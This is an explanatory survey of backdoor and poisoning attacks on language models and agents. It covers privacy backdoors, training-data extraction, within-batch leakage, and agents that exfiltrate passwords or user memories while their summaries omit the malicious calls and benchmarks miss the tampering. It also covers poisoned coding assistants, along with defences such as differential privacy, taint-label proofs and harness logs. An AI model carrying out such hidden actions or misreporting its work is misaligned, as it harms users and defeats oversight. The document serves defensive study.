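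The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the stored sentences, and a firm might supply them by publishing its model. Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from the small classifier with fewer than 10,000 queries and no access to the weights, but they had to feed it arbitrary numbers that no chat window would accept. A hospital that keeps its fine-tuned model private is therefore fairly safe from this version of the attack, but not from later attacks on language models.

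### Whether someone is in the data

Sometimes an attacker already has a person's details and only wants to know whether the model was trained on that person's data. Finding this out is called membership inference. If a hospital fine-tuned its model on letters from an HIV clinic, learning that a man's letter was among them reveals that he was a patient there.

Membership inference usually works poorly on pretraining data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, reports that existing attacks on individual pretraining texts do no better than guessing under rigorous test conditions. Fine-tuned models leak far more, because fine-tuning datasets are small and training often passes over them several times.

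In another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) showed how a publisher can increase this leakage. They trained language models to memorise a set of target records before release. When a victim then fine-tuned such a model, it got even better at predicting the targets in the victim's dataset and worse at predicting the rest, so the attacker could tell which ones the victim had used. For image models, the researchers instead made the targets unusually hard to predict, so that the model's predictions would improve noticeably on any the victim trained on.

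The table gives the share of training records that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the records outside the training data.

| Model | Target records | Ordinary starting model | Poisoned starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) | Invented names and contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) | Entries from a public dataset of personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
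| ClinicalBERT | Invented patients with rare diseases | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| CLIP (images) | Photographs from ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% |

For the public dataset of personal details, the attack also identified 66.4% of records that the attacker had not prepared for. The fine-tuned GPT-Neo models predicted ordinary text as well as before, so a routine quality check would not have revealed that they were compromised.

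Wen and colleagues put each planted record into the language models' training data ten times, so these results probably overstate the risk to a letter that appears only once. The leakage rate depended on the fine-tuning method too. The poisoned model leaked 32.6% of the records from the public dataset when fine-tuned with LoRA, but 4.9% with a version of LoRA that also stores the frozen weights at very low precision. The attacker also needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, which some programming interfaces provide but an ordinary chat window doesn't.

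Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test can mislead an attacker who has no other information. If the attacker tests 1,000 people, one of whom is in the ClinicalBERT training data, they can expect about ten false alarms, so a flagged person has only about a 9% chance of being in the data. If half of the 1,000 are in the data, the chance is nearly 99%. The attack is therefore most dangerous to people who the attacker already has reason to think are in the data.

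### Stealing training data by asking for it

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) extracted training text they didn't already know, using only the finished model's answers. Before releasing a model, they trained it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a question from its training data that began with a given word. After someone else fine-tuned the model on new questions, the same instruction made it repeat questions from the new data.

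They tested Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 questions. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word without knowing how any of them began, and 94.9% from the largest model when they knew the opening words. They extracted much more data than Feng and Tramèr did, from much larger models and with much less access.

Many fine-tuning programs train the model by default to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. The attack depends on this, because it is how the model memorises the questions. A model trained on the answers alone should therefore leak less, at least where the private details are in the questions. The attack also takes many requests, so an operator who limits or monitors them might notice it. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 answers for each opening word they tried, or up to 100,000 for the 50 most common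 words.

Checking the model in advance is less promising. Zhang and colleagues asked tampered models for their training data without using the secret instruction. If the secret instruction was a normal English sentence, a similar request extracted 26.7% of the questions in that data. This would look suspicious, since an untampered model gave up only 4.6%. If the secret instruction was meaningless text, the figure fell to 6.2%.

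This kind of attack works on natural sentences but fails on passwords, account numbers and other strings that follow no pattern. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted such strings by tampering with the code that comes with a model. Their code operated only within the training calculation, where it looked for strings that resembled secrets and made the model memorise each one with a label. After deployment, the attacker could ask the model for the secret stored under each label. The answers included a check code, which let the attacker distinguish real secrets from ones the model had made up.

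The attack recovered over 98% of the secrets that the researchers had planted in three datasets, including all of those in a dataset of medical questions. It worked even if the victim trained on a machine with no network connection. Four code scanners raised no alert, and AI models reviewed the code 30 times without recognising the theft. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist who traced the flow of data through the code by hand might find it. The simplest defence is to refuse models that need their publisher's code, but this would rule out nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

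All these attacks on fine-tuning data harm the firm that fine-tunes the model by exposing data it may have paid for, along with any passwords in it. The people described in the data lose their privacy, and most will never know which model was trained on it. These attacks don't expose anything from someone who only chats with the finished model, unless the operator later trains on the conversation.

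### Differential privacy and its settings

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the finished model. It applies to training procedures that include some randomness. Let $M$ be such a procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra example. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible finished models,

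$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with lower values protecting more. The other parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for failure, which Feng and Tramèr set to 0.00001. Ignoring $\delta$, including a patient's letter can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$, and at most about 2,981 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 8$. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the chatbot will link a patient's name to her diagnosis if the hospital leaves her letter out. Including the letter can raise this to at most about 2.7 in 10,000 when $\varepsilon = 1$, but to about 30% when $\varepsilon = 8$.

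Developers usually train with this guarantee using an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each step, it shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. More noise gives a lower $\varepsilon$ but generally a less useful model, so developers are tempted to choose a high $\varepsilon$. The proof behind DP-SGD assumes a worst case in which only one example affects a particular weight and does so every time it is used in training, while the attacker watches every step. Since real attackers usually see only the finished model, many researchers assumed that the true leakage was far below the guaranteed limit, which gave developers another reason to accept a high $\varepsilon$. Feng and Tramèr cite a production system with an $\varepsilon$ above 8.

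An attacker who tampers with the starting model can deliberately bring about most of that worst case. Feng and Tramèr built image classifiers with a neuron that activated for one target picture and no other. Each time the target came up in training, its gradient fell almost entirely on a few known weights. The attacker could query the model before and after fine-tuning to estimate how far those weights had moved, and so whether the target was in the data. The table compares the factor the guarantee permits with the factor this attack achieved, converted from the $\varepsilon$ values Feng and Tramèr calculated.

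| Guaranteed $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor allowed | Factor the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 148 | 37 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 317 |

The guarantee held in every row, but it didn't leave the wide safety margin that had been assumed. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a factor of 317 is still about nine times below the guarantee's limit, but it is more than enough to identify someone. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker learns very little, even from a model built to leak its data. An operator who doesn't trust the publisher should therefore choose $\varepsilon$ as if the full amount the guarantee allows will leak.

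These figures are for a small classifier in which the victim retrained only the last layer. They also assume that the target's whole gradient lands on the intended weights. Feng and Tramèr measured about 97%, so the real factors would be slightly lower. The attacker is also answering a yes-or-no question about a picture they already have, which is much easier than guessing an unknown secret. If a blind guess at a secret number has a one in a million chance of being right, training with $\varepsilon = 4$ limits the attacker's chance to at most about 55 in a million, plus $\delta$. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that training with $\varepsilon = 4$ reduced their theft of secrets from over 98% to zero.

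That protection removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks where the model needed fine-tuning to learn a new skill. Zhang and colleagues also found that differential privacy reduced leakage but often made the model much less useful. Li and colleagues add that malicious model code could switch the protection off during training. The mathematical guarantee does not hold if the attacker's code is part of the training procedure.

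The definition protects one example, but a patient may have written many. If ten letters come from the same person, applying the inequality ten times at $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. To protect patients, the hospital would have to treat everything from one patient as a single example.

### Leaks between people in the same batch

Differential privacy protects a model's training data but not the questions people type into the finished chatbot, which can leak to other people using it at the same time.

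The chips that run language models are most efficient when they do the same calculation on many inputs at once. Servers therefore collect requests from several people into a batch, run the model once on all of them and send each person their own reply. Inside the model, the requests are rows in the same large arrays of numbers. Each row should not affect the others, but whether it can depends on the operations in the model's architecture.

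In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added operations that break this separation. The attacker sends a request containing a trigger, and the model then moves information between the attacker's row and someone else's. They describe three attacks:

- **Reading.** The attacker receives a copy of the reply meant for another user, who still gets it as normal.
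- **Replacing.** Another user receives the reply to the attacker's request instead of their own.
- **Steering.** The model shifts its internal representation of another user's request in a direction the attacker has chosen, which changes the reply.

Once the trigger activates them, reading and replacing always work, because they only copy numbers from one row to another. Neither gives the attacker the other person's question, but the attacker can infer most of it from a reply about, for example, how to live with a new diagnosis.

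Steering is less certain, because its effect depends on how the model responds to the shift. It can make the model repeat the user's input in its reply, which exposes the input to anyone who can read it. Küchler and colleagues tested this on 100 text samples with three small language models. At the most effective point of insertion, the models repeated the input in 88%, 99% and 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack. Steering could also make all three refuse every request. In one example, a user who mentioned a stomach ache received a threat to report them to the security team. Results varied widely with the point of insertion, with refusal rates from 9% to 100% in one model. However, an attacker can try every point before releasing the model.

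All three attacks require someone to change the architecture before the operator deploys the model. That could be the publisher, an insider, or a third party who converts the model to another file format and uploads the result. Küchler and colleagues consider the third party the main risk, since code review at the largest AI companies may deter employees from making such a change. The change is easy to miss. In Gemma-2B, an open-weight Google model with more than 4,000 operations, reading and replacing together required 19 extra operations and added 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

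The attacker must also be able to use the service, and can't choose whose request lands in the same batch. Targeting a particular patient would therefore be difficult, but anyone who opened the hospital's chatbot could keep sending the trigger and collect the replies to strangers who happened to ask something at the same moment. A doctor who runs the model alone on her laptop is safe from this attack because her requests don't share a batch with anyone else's. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data from the company that owns the server, may not prevent the attack, since the model mixes the rows inside the protected area.

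### Proving that users cannot affect one another

Testers are unlikely to guess the trigger, so Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that inspects the model's architecture and tries to prove that information cannot pass between users, whatever they type.

The program gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation in the model. If an operation combines several numbers, its result carries the labels of all of them. At the end, each user's output should carry that user's label and no other. Recording every label on every number would take a lot of memory, so the program keeps only the lowest and the highest. When an operation combines two values with labels $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the result gets

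$$(\min(a, c),\ \max(b, d)).$$

A value that depends only on user 3 has the label $(3, 3)$. Combining it with a value that depends only on user 7 gives a result labeled $(3, 7)$, and the two different numbers mean that information from more than one user has mixed. The model's weights belong to no user, so they have a neutral label, $(+\infty, -\infty)$, which leaves any other label unchanged. Later operations can lower the first number or raise the second but can never make them equal again, so a backdoor can't hide the mixing with more calculations.

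The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, and an operator needs to do it only once for each version of a model. But each proof holds for only one input size. A backdoor could be active at other sizes, so the operator has to check every size the server will accept. The program works on models in ONNX, a common file format, and needs a separate rule for each type of operation. It can't handle models whose structure changes as they run.

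A proof also covers only the architecture. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server sorts requests and replies correctly and that the compiler translates the model faithfully. The check would miss a backdoor that a malicious compiler adds afterwards, as in *ImpNet*. It would also miss any backdoor in the weights that affects only the person who triggers it, such as one that makes the model give bad advice about a drug.

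Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 model files from a public collection on Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe at the sizes tested, found leakage between users in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The program could analyse a file only if it met several conditions, including that its array sizes were fixed and that a rule existed for each of its operations.

The leaks in those 269 files seem to be accidental. They came from dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse scale while the model runs. One standard operation sets the scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If one user's request produces an extreme value, the scale stretches and the model rounds everyone else's numbers more coarsely, which can slightly change their replies. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit. Even so, the reply a patient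 gets can depend on what a stranger asked, and an operator would not discover this by testing one request at a time.

Some mixture-of-experts models have a similar flaw. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In one design, each expert selects tokens from the whole batch, so one user's text can affect which of another user's tokens it selects. Two 2024 papers cited by Küchler and colleagues, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* and *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker can use this to extract other users' data without tampering with the model, though inefficiently.

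## Agents that act against the people who run them

A harmful answer from a chatbot usually does damage only when a person acts on it, but an agent's output goes to another program, which carries it out at once. Suppose the hospital lets its chatbot change appointments, and one of its programmers uses a coding agent on his own computer to maintain the website. If either model has a backdoor, the payload could cancel an appointment or steal a password without first deceiving anyone.

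### How text becomes action

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a program around the model, called a harness. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that agents share. The harness gives the model a text called the context, which contains the operator's instructions, a list of available tools and everything that has happened so far. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message.

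Write $c_k$ for the context at step $k$, $f$ for the model and $E$ for the part of the harness that runs tools. The model produces an action $a_k$, the tool returns a result $o_k$, and the harness adds both to the end of the context:

$$a_k = f(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k).$$

The results $o_k$ often come from web pages, files or emails, so an attacker can put a trigger in one of these without interacting with the agent directly. If a malicious call has the right format, the harness parses and runs it like any other. The final message is also an output of $f$, and no step in the cycle compares it with the earlier calls.

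An agent's tools often run with the permissions of the person who started it. If the programmer can read the hospital's database passwords, so can a command that his agent runs. Syros and colleagues point out that only these permissions limit the damage. Some of the damage is also irreversible. Someone can correct bad advice before a patient follows it, but nobody can recall a file of passwords that has reached an attacker.

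A malicious call is also easy to overlook among legitimate ones. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) expect users to review each call at first and then, once the agent has a record of correct work, to switch to automatic approval and read only its summary. They didn't test this on people, but it is plausible because people use agents to save work.

### From planted buttons to coding agents

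Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, were among the first to put backdoors in agents. They fine-tuned three open-weight models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to run commands on a Linux computer, use web pages and shop online. They poisoned half of the training examples. When the attacker types the trigger, the Linux agent downloads and runs a malicious program. For the other two agents, the attacker leaves the trigger where the agent will come across it. The browsing agent clicks an invisible button on a web page, and the shopping agent buys a product the attacker has listed.

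The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time for every model and task, and the agents never carried out the payload when the trigger was absent. But Wang and colleagues did little to hide the attack once it began. In a training example they print, the model's written reasoning states that it has detected the trigger.

*Malice in Agentland* showed that a small amount of poisoned training data can make an agent leak its users' data. It tested one agent that handled simulated customer-service requests and another that used simulated websites. The attack made them send the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server. The customer-service agent was trained on about 4,000 clean recordings plus some poisoned ones. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned recordings and worked in 1% of tasks with 80, but it worked in 97% with 100. With 200, models of 7 to 32 billion parameters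 leaked data in over 99% of tasks, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 47%.

The researchers then fine-tuned compromised agents on thousands of clean examples, as an operator might after downloading one. The customer-service agent still leaked data in over 90% of tasks, and the web agent did so in all of them. These results may overstate how well such backdoors survive, because the researchers had poisoned a quarter to a half of the training data. The attack requires far less, and a lightly poisoned model might recover more easily.

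The researchers also hid an instruction in the websites and tools that one agent used while making training recordings, then trained a new agent on those recordings. The training increased how often the same instruction made the new agent leak data, from 17% to 100% of customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% of web tasks. Because the trigger was the whole instruction, the training had made the agent far more vulnerable to one particular prompt injection. Whether a harmless-looking phrase could also cause leaks after this kind of tampering remains untested.

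Coding agents are a more tempting target, because they run commands on computers that often hold source code and passwords. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and model files can let an attacker run code through such agents. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that post, tested attacks on two open-weight models in three coding harnesses, with success rates of up to 96.2%. The trigger arrived in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file. Some payloads destroyed the files the agent was working on, which ended the task and would alert the user. Others ran alongside the task and let it finish.

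The agents in *BadAgent* wrote their actions in a text format that a particular harness had to interpret. Newer harnesses accept tool calls in standard formats, so one compromised model can attack users of different harnesses. Syros and colleagues could also tie the backdoor to one harness, which would let an attacker target that harness's users while the model behaves normally for everyone else.

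Fine-tuning on poisoned recordings made the models worse at long coding tasks. Brief reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor, and some of the compromised models scored higher than the clean ones on standard benchmarks. A programmer who chose a model by its scores would have a reason to pick a compromised one. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chatbots, because an attacker needs both stages of training, but they expect this barrier to fall.

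### An extra call that the reply leaves out

Pallakonda and colleagues designed an attack to go unnoticed by a user who reads all of the agent's replies. They used language models to write roughly 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands, and made two training examples from each. In the clean copy, the operator's instructions gave a date before 2026. In the poisoned copy, the date was in 2026 and the assistant made one extra call, which uploaded settings that often include passwords and access keys. The copies were otherwise identical, including the assistant's replies.

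The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,181 of these pairs, which took about half an hour on four data-centre graphics processors. They trained comparison models only on the clean copies. The table shows the results for 1,000 new requests, each tested with both an earlier date and a 2026 date.

| Model | Correct call, earlier date | Hidden upload, earlier date | Hidden upload, 2026 date | Replies that mention the upload |
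|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, clean fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, poisoned fine-tuning | 88.0% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 8 billion parameters, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8 billion, clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8 billion, poisoned fine-tuning | 89.3% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 0% |

Someone who downloaded a poisoned model would get a better agent than the original, because the fine-tuning taught it to choose the right commands. General benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the original on average across 18 benchmarks. The smaller poisoned model lost nearly 7 points, but so did the one fine-tuned on clean data.

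An attacker who uses a date as the trigger largely avoids the trade-off between reaching many users and escaping notice in testing. In tests run before 2026, the trigger never appears unless the tester changes the date, so $q_{\text{test}} = 0$. From the first day of 2026, it appears in every conversation that gives the agent the date, so $q_{\text{use}}$ is close to 1. But the attack then begins everywhere on the same day, and even one operator watching what its agents send out may discover the backdoor and warn the rest.

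The payload in these experiments was always the same upload. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ with other payloads, other triggers or larger models.

### Why an agent's summary is not a record

None of the replies in the test mentioned the upload. Even when the researchers made the models' word choice much more random, fewer than 0.4% of replies did. By contrast, the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when the researchers put the same upload and its result in its context.

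Fine-tuning did not reward the models for hiding the upload. The reply in each poisoned example came from a conversation with no upload, so the models learned to reply as if none had happened. The researchers also tried adding reinforcement learning, which included a small reward for not mentioning the upload, but fine-tuning had already removed almost every mention.

An untampered agent's closing message may often be accurate, but a compromised agent's message can read like a first-hand report and still omit a malicious tool call, because the same weights produce both the call and the message. Asking the agent whether it did anything else has the same weakness, since the compromised model also produces the answer. If the hospital used its coding agent's summaries as the official record of changes to the website, and the agent left out the code that stole a password, an investigator tracing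 the theft through that record would find only the work the programmer had asked for.

The model's written reasoning may reveal more than its final reply. Syros and colleagues found that their backdoor hardly worked unless the poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. A user who read the reasoning might therefore have caught the attack, even if the final reply mentioned only the requested task. But the model generates its reasoning too, so a user who finds nothing suspicious there can't conclude that the agent did only what was asked.

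The harness's own log of the calls it ran is a better record. In Pallakonda and colleagues' test, 95% to 97% of the hidden uploads came together with the command the user needed, so a log would show the upload next to the expected command. The log would also have helped a tester who never tried the 2026 date, because across 1,000 requests with earlier dates, the smaller poisoned model made the upload three times and the larger one six times.

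Logs can be altered or incomplete. A command that runs with the user's permissions can change any file the user can, which may include the log, so the harness needs to keep a copy where the agent can't write. The log may also show only the start of an attack. If a call downloads and runs a script, the harness records the call but not necessarily everything the script does.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

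Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to find out how much poisoned data their attack needed. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the upload in at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the training data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

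Near the threshold, the attack's success depended largely on chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training error was almost the same in all four, so a developer who had unknowingly used poisoned data could not have told from that error whether the model had learned the backdoor.

The clean examples did, however, teach the model when to leave out the upload. The table shows how many of the models with an installed backdoor kept it tied to the trigger, meaning they made the upload in at most 2% of requests with an earlier date.

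| Training data | Models with the backdoor | Backdoor tied to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples do not outnumber clean ones | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Poisoned examples outnumber clean ones | 27 | 7 (26%) |

When most examples were poisoned, most models learned to make the upload routinely. That would make the attack much easier to discover, since anyone who checked the calls in ordinary use would soon see the upload.

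A malicious publisher can avoid this problem by including enough clean examples. If an attacker slips poisoned examples into someone else's dataset, they would probably be a minority of the data anyway, but getting hundreds of them past whoever checks the data would be harder. The model would also be less certain to learn to connect the upload with the date, because the clean examples in this experiment came from the same kinds of conversation as the poisoned ones, and unrelated clean data might not teach the distinction as well.

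In *Malice in Agentland*, 100 poisoned recordings were enough, so the threshold of 750 is not a general safety limit. The two studies used different models, training methods and tasks, and their triggers may also explain part of the gap. A date is a small detail in the operator's instructions, while the customer-service agent's trigger was text placed immediately before the malicious call, which may be easier to learn, though nobody has tested this explanation.

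### Stealing what an assistant remembers

Many assistants store facts about their users. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack on agents that can look up these facts and fetch information from the internet. The triggers are words that people naturally use when they ask about a subject, such as the name of a dementia drug or a combination of terms from livestreaming. When a trigger appears, the agent looks up the user's details, sends them to the attacker's server in a request that resembles an ordinary search, and then answers the question.

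The publisher can advertise the model as a specialist in the chosen subject, so the people most likely to download it are also the most likely to use the trigger words. In Zhang and Pei's main scenario, the victim is a streamer who performs as an animated character and wants to keep her real identity private. Their medical version targets people who care for someone with Alzheimer's disease. An assistant that has helped a carer for months may have stored as much about the patient as about the carer, even if the patient has never used it.

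Zhang and Pei tested the attack on three open-weight models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, using invented user data and 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger. The agents looked up and sent the data in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered requests, and their scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. Agents with a single-word trigger also leaked data in about 1% of requests that didn't contain the word. Requiring two or more words together reduced this to 0.3% or less.

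Those false alarms come from 5,000 general requests, few of which were probably closely related to dementia or livestreaming. The rate could be higher among carers who ask related questions without using the trigger words. If so, more of them would lose their data, but a tester who knew the subject would also be more likely to notice the attack.

A single request can take only what the assistant has already stored. To get more, the attacker's server sends back text that helps answer the question but also encourages the user to reveal something new. It might mention that the answer depends on the user's region, so that the assistant asks where they live. The text also contains the trigger words, which can keep the backdoor active in the next turn even if the user doesn't repeat them.

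Zhang and Pei estimated the total loss for a user with ten private facts, assuming that each successful turn exposes two new ones. They took the chance that the backdoor activates as 97.0%. The server's text then has to get past the operator's filters to reach the model, which it did 81.2% of the time with the more effective of two products. Multiplying these gives a success probability $p$ of about 0.79 per turn. If the turns are independent, the expected loss after five of them is

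$$2 \times 5 \times p \approx 7.9,$$

which is close to the 7.8 facts that Zhang and Pei report.

That estimate assumes a user who always continues the conversation and answers. If the chance of this is 50% at each turn, Zhang and Pei put the loss at about 2.6 facts, and at 25% it falls to about 0.8. These figures are less reliable than they look because their formula adds up $2p^t$ over the turns, which treats the first failure as the end of the attack. For a fully cooperative user, the formula gives about 5.2 facts after five turns instead of 7.8. Zhang and Pei also calculated all these totals from the success rates of separate steps rather than measuring them in whole conversations.

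The estimate could be too low because it assumes two facts per turn. In the agents described, one look-up can return a user's name, location, contact details and conversation history. If the assistant has already stored all ten facts, the attacker might get them in the first turn, without having to encourage the user to say more. The attack needs both access to the stored facts and a route to the attacker's server, so an operator can limit the loss by restricting either.

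### Who could release such an agent

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker trains the model and then publishes it. Their results therefore apply better to people who download little-known agents than to customers of large AI companies, whose models outsiders can't simply retrain. The tested models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. An outsider may still be able to influence a large company's model through its training data, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed that text posted on the web can be enough to make an agent run an attacker's command.

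All of these attacks took place in laboratories. Microsoft has also shown that small edits to a model's weights can create a backdoor, but says it has not yet seen anyone use that technique (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Someone whose agent secretly uploaded their passwords would still get working code and an ordinary reply, and might never connect a later break-in with the model.

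The attacker doesn't have to be the model's original publisher. Other people quickly repackage popular models as quantized versions, which many people run on their own computers. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever makes such a version could add a backdoor to it. If the hospital's programmer downloads one, he is trusting the person who repackaged it as well as the company whose name is on the model.

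## Unsafe code and false medical advice

A model without any tools can still do serious harm if someone acts on what it writes. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's chatbot how much of a new painkiller she can take, and a backdoor makes it recommend twice the safe dose. For her to come to harm, the trigger has to come up, the model has to give the false answer, she has to accept it, and the extra dose has to hurt her. With the earlier symbols for the number of conversations, the trigger's frequency and the payload's success rate, the expected number of people harmed is

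$$N \, q_{\text{use}} \, s \, a \, h,$$

where $a$ is the share of people who act on the false answer and $h$ is the share of those who suffer harm as a result.

Research on poisoning has concentrated on $s$. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists six standard measures of an attack: its success rate, the model's normal performance, the amount of poison needed, persistence, stealth, and whether the poisoned examples carry correct labels. All six describe the model or its training data, and none measures how many people believe a wrong answer or how much it harms them.

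### Hiding the flaw in the training data

The first attacks on coding assistants planted insecure code in public repositories, where a developer's scanner might find it before training. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) avoids this by replacing a telltale word in the insecure code with some other word in each poisoned example. The replacement also appears in the request, so the model learns to copy a word from the request into the code. When a programmer's file later contains the missing telltale word, the model copies it and completes the insecure code. CodeBreaker, a later attack, used a language model to rewrite the insecure code so that scanners would no longer flag it.

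Both attacks aim to get flawed code onto the programmer's screen. Few researchers have tested with human participants whether programmers then keep it.

### What developers did with poisoned suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked mainly in security. The researchers used the TrojanPuzzle method to poison a 6.1-billion-parameter model and built it into a popular code editor. Ten developers had a version that wrote whole snippets from a description, ten had one that completed the line they were typing, and ten had no assistant. None of the developers knew that the assistant was poisoned.

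The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, retrieve student records from a database and look up a website's internet address. The triggers were programming terms that anyone doing these tasks would naturally use. The table shows how many developers had each flaw in their finished code and, in parentheses, the share who had kept the assistant's insecure suggestion. Injection flaws let an outsider insert their own commands into the program.

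| Flaw in the finished code | Snippet assistant | Line-completion assistant | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the snippet assistant kept its insecure code in 33 of 40 cases. Most of them skimmed the suggestion, checked that it ran and submitted it. The line-completion assistant had less influence because most people in that group started from code they had found on the web. Security specialists did no better overall, and all eight who had an assistant ended up with an insecure key. One of them first chose a safe encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error he accepted the weak mode that the assistant offered.

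The share of poisoned suggestions that people keep can overstate the damage the poison adds. Nine in ten developers using the snippet assistant wrote the database flaw, but so did nine in ten with no assistant. For the other three flaws, the rate was 50 to 69 percentage points higher in the snippet group than in the unassisted group. The poison may not explain all of that gap, because no group used an untampered assistant. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people using an ordinary AI tool also wrote significantly less secure code.

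The developers were also short of time and working on tasks that didn't matter to them, so they may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, they had to read and paste each snippet themselves, whereas a programmer who hands a whole task to a coding agent may never look at the code.

### Political words and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

A commercial model has shown a much weaker pattern of the same kind. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase in the instructions about who the code was for. Without the phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the phrase described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

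CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though 43% is closer. The researchers collected 250 responses for each wording, so the Tibet figure represents 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. They compared 121 wordings, so some large differences would arise by chance. They report statistically significant effects for several wordings, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement, but don't describe any correction for the number of comparisons. A language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded.

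The researchers then requested a complete website for a Uyghur community. In one version, anyone could open the administrator's page and read the members' data. Every repetition of this request produced a website with severe flaws, while a request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

These tests don't establish that anyone planted a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* deliberately trained a model to write exploitable code under a chosen condition, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek did the same. CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, with worse code as a side effect. The size of the effect fits an accident better than a typical backdoor, since nearly three-quarters of the responses to the Tibet wording had no vulnerability. But a careful attacker might also choose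 a small effect, so this isn't conclusive. A Uyghur activist whose details leaked from such a website would be in the same danger whether the flaw was planted or accidental.

### False medical facts in training data

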